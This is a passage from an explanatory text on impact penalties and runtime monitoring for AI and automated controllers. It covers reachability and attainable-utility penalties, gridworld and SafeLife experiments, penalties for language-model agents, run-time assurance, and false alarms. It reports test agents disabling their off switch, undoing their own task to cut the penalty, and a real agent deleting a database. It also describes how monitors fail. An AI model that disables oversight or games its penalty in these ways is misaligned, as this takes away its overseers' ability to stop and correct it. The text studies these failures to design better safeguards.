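The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the machine began. With this baseline, the machine is also penalised for changes that people or the weather cause, so it can reduce its penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, but it takes the sushi off the belt because nobody can restore sushi that the customer has eaten. At the pumping station, the controller would be penalised if rain raised the tank from 500 to 800 cubic metres, and it could reduce that penalty by opening the river gate to bring the tank back to 500.

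The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the machine had done nothing since it started. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can lead a machine to undo the benefit of its own task, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change at every later step, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

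*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the machine has already done. The machine is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

However, a machine with this baseline also gains nothing by cleaning up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to go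 back and shut the door.

Undoing a change is therefore harmful when it cancels the purpose of the task and useful when it removes a by-product. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the inaction baseline, and would prevent harmful undoing by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to keep the vase safe may also be large enough to make other damage worthwhile. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes would also lose reward if it were switched off, and the method does not suit tasks that never finish, such as running a pumping station.

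### Measuring the change

One crude measure of change is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead counts how many possible states of the world the machine has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

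R(x; y) = γ^N

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a number at or just below 1. If no route exists, R is zero. The measure is then

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s))

In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, ignoring states that have become easier to reach.

Suppose a robot has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The quickest way pushes the box into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently. Pushing it to the right leaves it movable but takes longer, which lowers the robot's score by 2 points. Of 100 possible states, the robot loses access to 50 if the box is in the corner and 5 if it is on the right. With γ at 1, d is therefore 0.5 for the corner and 0.05 for the right. If the penalty applies once, the robot takes the longer way when λ × 0.45 exceeds 2, so λ must be above about 4.4. The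 crude measure gives both moves the maximum value, because either one leaves the robot on the wrong side of the box and unable to restore the original arrangement. Under that measure, no value of λ would make the robot avoid the corner.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The machine learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each goal i, which is the total reward it could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing:

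penalty(s, a) = sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The method relies on damage affecting many goals at once. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so it probably also interferes with the goal the designer forgot.

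The vertical bars make the penalty the same for gains in ability as for losses. Gains have to count, even though a more capable machine seems harmless, because a machine that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that action.

The *future task* method, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, pays a bonus for leaving the world fit for whatever the machine may have to do next:

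bonus(s) = β × D × sum over tasks i of F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that task i would take from state s, and β is the weight. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, each future task was to bring about one particular state of the world, and all states were equally likely to be the goal.

In this form the bonus brings back the sushi problem, because uneaten sushi keeps more future tasks possible. The researchers therefore replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is an inaction baseline. If γ is 0.9 and a task would take five steps from the baseline, the agent earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 when it could do the task in five steps or fewer, but only 0.9⁸ = 0.43 when its actions have made the task take eight. A task that needs the sushi earns nothing even if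 the agent saves it, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline. In deterministic environments, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

### The calculation for the pumping station

Suppose the controller at the pumping station has two auxiliary goals, to keep the river clean and to hold a reserve in the tank that can feed the treatment works steadily overnight. Draining the tank by either route reduces the reserve, but only draining it through the gate affects the river. The figures are invented and leave out the scale.

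| Action | Task reward | Change in river value | Change in reserve value | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 − 0.5 × 12 = 3 | 9 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 |
| Pump to treatment | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 | 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6.7 |

The controller opens the gate at a weight of 0.1 and pumps at 0.5. The two actions tie when 9 − 12λ = 7 − 3λ, at a weight of about 0.22. If doing nothing earns zero and carries no penalty, then above a weight of about 2.33 the total for pumping is negative and the controller lets the tank fill. Dividing the penalty by the scale would change the weights needed to produce these choices, but not the choices themselves. For example, if doing nothing left each auxiliary value at 10, the scale would be 20 and a weight of 10 would have the same effect as 0.5 does here.

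### Tests in small simulated rooms

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. In the 2018 tests, desired behaviour scored 1 and unsafe behaviour scored 0. With no penalty, an agent scored 0 in the box test. It also scored 0 with the crude measure, whatever the baseline, but scored close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility.

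In the sushi and vase tests, however, an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 and 0.98, respectively. Adding a relative reachability penalty lowered the sushi score to 0 when it used the starting-state baseline, and lowered the vase score to 0 when it used the inaction baseline with γ below 1. A badly chosen penalty can therefore cause harm that the task reward alone would not. The stepwise baseline avoided both failures.

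These scores also make the penalties look more effective than they would be in practice. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included side effects. A designer who doesn't know what the side effects are can't choose a weight that way.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests in 2019, with 30 random auxiliary goals.

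| Penalty | Tests passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled the off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 | Disabled the off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | 3 | Disabled the off switch, blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | 4 | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
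| Attainable utility, losses only | 4 | Disabled the off switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | 5 | Nothing |

In the crate test, five random goals were enough. This supports the idea that damage to one goal tends to damage others, though that is more likely to be true in a room with only a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability failed because of its baseline and because it does not count gains. They expect it would pass all five tests if both were changed.

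In the 2020 tests of the future task bonus, an agent with no bonus caused two side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and three in a puzzle with three. Rewarding the agent only for being able to return to the start made no difference, because both puzzles require irreversible moves. An exact calculation of the future task bonus, with a baseline, eliminated side effects in the two-box puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box one. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box one.

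### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. Disturbing one cell can therefore wreck a pattern some distance away. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its points, but the side-effect score measures how much the final positions of the green cells differ from where they would have been without the agent.

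The researchers tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On a building task in static surroundings, a penalty weight of 1 cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48% to 42%. A weight of 2 cut them to 0.13 and 27%.

Other levels contain sources that keep producing yellow cells at random. In a removal task on these levels, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed the new cells to return the grid to its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. When the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

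In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility on SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

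| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In the levels with random cells, these results are much better than those of agents with the starting-state penalty, which usually earned nothing. But on two of the three static tasks, agents with the starting-state penalty caused less damage, though they also earned less reward. The team also tested its agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test on one task, side effects tended to rise with the number of different training levels, but they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which the researchers could not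 explain.

### Larger environments and language-model agents

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a thousand states require about a million comparisons. Attainable utility needs only one learned value per goal. On SafeLife, it increased training time on a graphics processor from about six hours to eight, which few developers would consider too long.

Observation is a harder problem than computing time. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a policy paper, says that impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings, because advanced agents cannot fully observe their surroundings. A coding agent cannot list every possible state of a company's systems, let alone what the company's customers are doing with them.

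Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, get around this by replacing the learned values with scores from other language models. Each scoring model rates a proposed action and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The weight changes during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (violation − target rate)

If the step size η is 0.1 and the target violation rate is 10%, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near 10%.

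They tested the method on text adventure games in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the scoring. In one game, the violation rate without a penalty was 21.5% and the average reward was 54. A target of 10% gave a rate of 10.9% and a reward of 49, while a target of 5% gave a rate of 6.2% and a reward of 39.5. Always taking the default action gave no violations and a reward of 35.

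The weight can adjust only if something detects each violation soon after it happens, but the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for weeks. The method also assumes that the default action is harmless. Overman and Bayati add that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also gives up part of the original aim of covering harms that nobody had named, because its scoring models and detector rely on categories of misconduct.

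Other recent work on language-model agents penalises named harms directly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model on command-line tasks with a reward for success and a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13 per task, so the agent did not avoid violations by doing less. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this test provides little evidence of how the penalty would affect a competent agent's success rate. On the paper's simpler office and system-administration tasks, success stayed high.

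In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask each other for favours, some of which can harm a team outside the exchange. This is close to how secondary harm occurs in an office. A penalty for harmful favours cut the rate of harm among these risky favours by less than half, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

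A software agent also needs a definition of doing nothing. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes fixing this definition in a contract before the agent starts, so that the operator cannot later choose a baseline that understates an action's effects. An action counts as a side effect if it changes a listed outside system, such as a database or a set of permissions, and the agent cannot undo the change by itself within an agreed time and cost. Deleting PocketOS's storage volume would qualify. Tools could help identify which actions are hard to undo. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these marks are only advisory.

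### Harms that the penalty misses

An auxiliary goal can measure only effects on things the machine's model includes. Suppose the pumping controller has no information about the river, so only the overnight reserve counts. The gate then scores 9 − 4λ and pumping scores 7 − 3λ. Pumping scores highest only when the weight λ is between 2 and 2.33, and above that doing nothing scores highest. The useful range was much wider, from 0.22 to 2.33, when the model included the river.

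Even a machine with a complete model may measure the wrong thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the attainable utility and future tasks penalties protect the machine's own options. Such penalties can miss secondary harm. The fatal release at Cleveland Dam used only a small part of the reservoir, so a controller that measured only its ability to hold or release water would have registered very little change.

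Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect other people's interests. Turner and colleagues suggest training a machine on relevant goals, such as handling vases, before giving it a more ambitious task. The machine would then be penalised for anything that affects those goals. This is less work than listing every way to break a vase, but someone still has to identify the interests to protect, such as those of vase owners or anglers.

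The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it produces. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't correct this, because mass ranks the two reactions wrongly. Auxiliary values can distinguish good changes from bad ones, but the designer has to specify those values correctly, which is the problem the penalty was meant to avoid.

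The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) is penalised only for changes that it estimates to be negative, so it is free to improve things. But this may lose a protection that Turner and colleagues gained by also penalising increases in an agent's abilities, because disabling an off switch makes a machine more able.

### Choosing the weight

If the weight is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the machine stops doing its task. The change can be abrupt. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the weight, λ, so the total reward was 1 − λ, and no agent with a weight above 1 ever finished. On SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when its final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

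The range of useful penalty sizes can also be narrow. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a penalty for invalid actions helped when it was a fortieth of the reward for success, but it made training unstable at a tenth and had no effect at a hundredth. Invalid actions are not side effects, but a designer of an impact penalty would have to search for a workable size in the same way.

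Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the machine does its job. This method doesn't require knowing the side effects. Lindner and colleagues reply that the steps may skip the useful range. For example, the pumping controller that has no information about the river does nothing at a weight of 5 or 2.5, then opens the gate at 1.25. The designer would see the tank going down and have every reason to stop there. Smaller steps would have found a weight just below 2.33, at which the controller pumps. This is an argument for lowering the weight slowly in a simulator, and for checking how the machine does its job as well as whether it does it.

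### Delayed effects

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so a stepwise penalty never counts the damage. Researchers address this by running longer simulations of what happens if the agent drops the vase and if it does nothing, then comparing the results.

The off-switch test shows how much this matters. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. It loses little by doing nothing on the first step, because it can still disable the switch on the second. With γ at 0.996, as in the 2019 experiments, and staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with being shut down gives 250. The version of the agent that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the test for this reason.

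The successful agents had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. A real controller would need a model of the river that stays reliable for as long as a release takes to travel downstream. The simulations also usually assume that the machine does nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the simulation, cannot prepare to land. They recommend simulating what the machine would really do next, though a designer would then need to predict the machine's behaviour as well as its surroundings.

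### When doing nothing is dangerous

Some surroundings, such as the weather, are so sensitive that any action changes almost everything about them. A penalty for changing them then either stops the machine from acting or fails to distinguish harmless disturbance from damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, since moving a chair may alter next month's weather without making a hurricane more likely.

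For machines that control something continuously, doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If doing nothing at the pumping station means leaving the pumps off, a half-full tank overflows after an hour and a quarter in a storm. Switching on the pumps prevents a flood, so it counts as a large change and receives a large penalty.

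The designer can instead use a known safe course of action as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider this difficult in general, but many pumping stations already have suitable rules based on water levels. If those rules would also require opening the gate in a severe storm, the machine is not penalised for a necessary release.

Penalising a machine for departing from the existing rules discourages it from improving on them but not from repeating their mistakes. At the Lisbon station, a heavy penalty of this kind would have discouraged the learned controller from cutting the number of alarms. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the designer can avoid this problem by having the machine ask a person before acting when the penalty value is high, so that a large change needs approval but does not automatically lose reward.

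## Monitoring a machine while it runs

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a machine's state or actions while it operates. Unlike a penalty built into the machine's goal, it can still work when the machine's reasoning has gone wrong. At the hypothetical pumping station, a monitor might receive the tank level, the inflow, the state of each pump and the controller's next command. It could check whether the tank is about to overflow and, if so, trigger an alarm in the control room, hand control to a simpler program, or warn people by the river with a siren, which Cleveland Dam did not have in 2020.

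### What a monitor checks

The simplest monitors check a machine against a written rule. A monitor for the station's ten-minute rule on closing the river gate needs little more than a timer. It reports a violation if the gate is still open after ten minutes, but by then a gate that passes 400 cubic metres an hour has released 67 cubic metres. The monitor also has the same loophole as the rule, so it doesn't report a gate that closes briefly every ten minutes.

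According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), engineers developed runtime monitoring as a lighter alternative to *model checking*, which tests a rule against every state a system could reach. Complex systems have too many states to check this way. A monitor examines only the states the machine enters, so it works for complex systems but provides a weaker guarantee.

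When nobody has written a rule for a harm, a monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs instead. A car's vision system cannot identify a kind of object that was missing from its training data. Gadd argues in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* that the system should still detect which parts of the scene it cannot interpret.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor called FIPER for robots that learn from demonstrations. It uses two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The copy is inaccurate on data unlike those runs, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

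A robot may cope well with an unfamiliar situation, such as a block of a new size, so FIPER also generates many possible plans for the robot's next movements and measures how scattered they are. It counts the plans as fairly certain if they split cleanly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but not if they are spread over everything in between. FIPER raises an alarm only if both unfamiliarity and scatter are high over a short period.

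*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour by testing whether a robot's plans are consistent over time. A stalled robot may pass this test because it keeps producing the same plan, so Sentinel separately checks for robots that stall or drift off course.

A monitor can also check a proposed action before the machine carries it out. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a rule of this form:

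action carried out = proposed action, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup action

Suppose the station's tank holds 850 cubic metres in a storm and the controller proposes stopping the pumps for ten minutes. The monitor predicts that the tank would then hold 917 cubic metres, above the working limit of 900, so it runs the pumps at full power instead, which leaves 867.

Software agents need checks that predict a command's effects before it runs, because agents can do damage faster than anyone can respond. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so an alarm after the command would have come too late to prevent the loss. But a monitor that could not tell which data a storage volume held might have let the deletion through. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that AI agents write out as they work, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal.

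### A trusted controller behind an advanced one

Blocking an unsafe action does little good unless something safer can take over. The *Simplex architecture* pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to prove safe, with a simple one that engineers trust. The advanced controller runs the machine until a monitor detects a *switching condition*, and then the simple one takes over. Lui Sha described this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), the resulting system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

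*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with list sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts the list. A small verified program ensures that the fast program only rearranges the items, then checks that they are in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

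Controlling a physical machine is harder because a monitor often cannot determine whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject any command after which the trusted controller might be unable to recover. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

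Aviation engineers now call this approach *run-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies it mainly to drones. In addition to the two controllers, the monitor and the switch, the standard requires a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. The standard is meant for software that developers cannot certify by the usual methods, such as neural networks. Developers can update the advanced controller without proving the whole system safe again, but ASTM warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

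The standard limits the conditions in which the machine may operate. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that every operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or rule out operating in that condition. At the pumping station, a backup that only runs the pumps is enough in dry weather, but in an eight-hour storm sewage arrives faster than the pumps can remove it, so the backup must also be able to open the river gate.

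### The last recoverable moment

A machine can be certain to cause harm before it has broken any rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch while the backup can still succeed, and it has to allow for its own delay:

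distance needed to stop = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres a second and can slow by 8 metres a second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must act at least 35 metres from the wall. If the monitor acted at 30 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 9 metres a second, even though 30 metres is 5 metres more than the braking distance.

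ASTM therefore requires two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole safety system has failed. The inner one triggers the backup. The gap between them must be wide enough to cover everything from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, with a margin for error. The designer should also prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. Some systems do this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition for resuming the advanced controller is met.

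Switching too early also causes problems. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From this, the designers decided that the system should take over no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the takeover does not count as a nuisance. This leaves the system about 1.5 seconds in which it can step in and still save the aircraft.

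### Faulty data

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the machine can make the same mistake, as DART's collision-avoidance routine did when it relied on the guidance system's bad position data. If the pumping station's only level sensor sticks at 500 cubic metres, the controller may leave the pumps off because the tank appears to have plenty of room, and the monitor will not detect the problem. A second sensor of a different type, such as a float switch near the top of the tank, would reveal it.

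ASTM's standard describes two kinds of check on incoming data. The first rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, but would accept a tank reading of 500. The second compares separate measurements using a known model of how the system behaves. With the pumps off and 400 cubic metres an hour flowing in, the tank should gain about 33 cubic metres in five minutes, so if the reading stays at 500, one of the measurements is wrong. Gadd uses a similar check on cars, rejecting estimates of motion that a car could not make, such as moving sideways.

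Separate sensors also need checks, because they can fail too, as the float switches at West Point did despite being independent of the main control system. A monitor that acts on bad data can also cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not take over when a component it depends on has failed. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third.

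### The time budget

A monitor prevents harm only if it can finish its work in time:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Suppose the station's pumps stop when the tank holds 850 cubic metres. The tank has room for another 150, so it overflows in 45 minutes at the normal inflow of 200 cubic metres an hour, and in 22.5 minutes at the storm inflow of 400. Suppose also that the level sensor reports every five minutes and the monitor waits for three abnormal readings in a row. The table uses invented delays to compare a station where an operator decides what to do with one that switches to its backup automatically.

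| | Operator decides | Automatic switch |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | None |
| Action | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Latest starting level, normal inflow | 900 cubic metres | 933 cubic metres |
| Latest starting level, storm | 800 cubic metres | 867 cubic metres |

The operator has time to spare in dry weather but would be too late in a storm. The automatic switch finishes 2.5 minutes before the overflow, with 983 cubic metres in the tank. If the backup then restarted the pumps and did nothing else, the tank would still overflow ten minutes later, so the backup also has to open the river gate.

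The last two rows give the highest level at which the process can begin and still finish before the tank overflows. A monitor with a single fixed trigger would have to use the storm figure all year. If the trigger were based on level alone, it would go off in many storms when the pumps were working normally. Requiring both a high level and stopped pumps would avoid most of those alarms.

### False alarms

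When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's software agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

true alarms per day = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms per day = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

There are about 100 false alarms for every true one. If a person took five minutes to check each alarm, the false ones would take more than eight hours a day. Detecting every harmful action would barely change the ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms a day, and 0.01% would leave one.

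Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If each had the rates above and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both flag the same harmless action only once a day on average, and together they would still catch 90% of harmful ones. But monitors that share a sensor or a model tend to make the same mistakes. Waiting for several abnormal readings also helps, but it delays the alarm. Römer and colleagues found that their monitors flagged most successful runs when they judged each moment separately instead of over a short period.

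The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter jets with lifts. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person. An F-16 that pulls up for no reason interrupts its mission. One pilot told researchers that a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off and lose its protection.

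### Results from robots and plants

Two monitors recently tested on robots examine the activity inside the neural network that controls a robot arm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, MIND, which breaks this activity down into features that match recognisable facts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". MIND learns how these features behave in successful and failed runs. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND can report that the robot is about to close its gripper too early.

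Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the same kind of internal activity to estimate how much of the task remains, and compare it with the time elapsed:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed ÷ average time of a successful run)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, a robot at step 60 should have 40% of the task left. If the estimate of the remaining work is 70% instead, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. This method needs only successful runs for training, which matters where staging failures would be dangerous.

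| Monitor | Test | Good runs flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Simulated arm, four tasks | 3% | 99% |
| | Physical arm, stove task | One run (13%) | 8 of 11 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulated arm, six tasks | 5% | 64% |
| Römer and colleagues, both signals required | Three simulated and two physical tasks | 35% | 91% |
| Römer and colleagues, either signal enough | Same five tasks | 95% | 100% |

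These tests used different robots and tasks, so they do not show which monitor is best. A designer can also change a monitor's results considerably by adjusting its alarm threshold. With a stricter threshold, FIPER flagged only 16% of good runs but caught 72% of failures.

Many alarms also came late. Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway and 54% by three-quarters. That may be soon enough to keep a robot from wasting an hour but too late to prevent it from dropping a knife. MIND was quicker in simulation, typically raising the alarm 10 steps after the failure began.

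The monitors were less reliable on physical robots. The main version of MIND did not clearly beat chance there, and the 8 of 11 in the table comes from a variant. In a cup-stacking task, the same approach caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor scored between 0.26 and 0.92 on six physical tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored lowest on pouring coffee beans without spilling them. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the camera image that the network's activity hardly changes.

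A monitor that reads a robot's internal activity is fast because the robot has already done most of the computing. But it relies on the robot's own camera and interpretation of the scene, which is a form of the shared-sensor problem. It may work well when the robot's network registers the failure, but miss harm that the network does not represent.

Monitors for industrial plants can also perform worse on real equipment than in simulation. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the older statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time. On the real facility, detection rates fell by different amounts for different detectors and disturbances, and neural networks did worst.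 Blakely designed the disturbances as attacks, so the rates may differ for accidental faults, but the results give operators good reason to test a monitor on the actual plant before relying on it.

### Human supervisors

A person can notice danger and still be unable to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to pull out of the dive. Judging by the average rate of descent, the three calls took about four seconds. The cockpit also sounded a warning, but the student could not respond to it or to the calls. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

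Supervisors do better when they have one machine to watch and a way to stop it. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the operator stopped the robot arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong. On the stove task, MIND's alarms typically came two seconds before the operator acted, a small advantage over a person who was already paying close attention. The advantage would probably be greater over someone watching twenty arms or doing other work at the same time.

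Too many alarms can leave even a skilled crew without a clear picture of what is happening, as 2,315 alarms did at West Point. A legal duty to supervise does not give a supervisor more time or better information. Designers can help by having the monitoring system handle emergencies automatically and leaving people the decisions that can wait. On the F-16, for example, pilots choose in advance between a normal safety margin and a smaller one for low flying. They can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or switch the system off.

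Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off, knew it was 98% reliable, and had learned its manoeuvre in training. People often assume at first that a machine is perfect and lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake, so a few early false alarms can reduce their trust for a long time. Operators who have dismissed 100 false alarms in a day may well dismiss a real one.

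## Limiting the actions a machine can take

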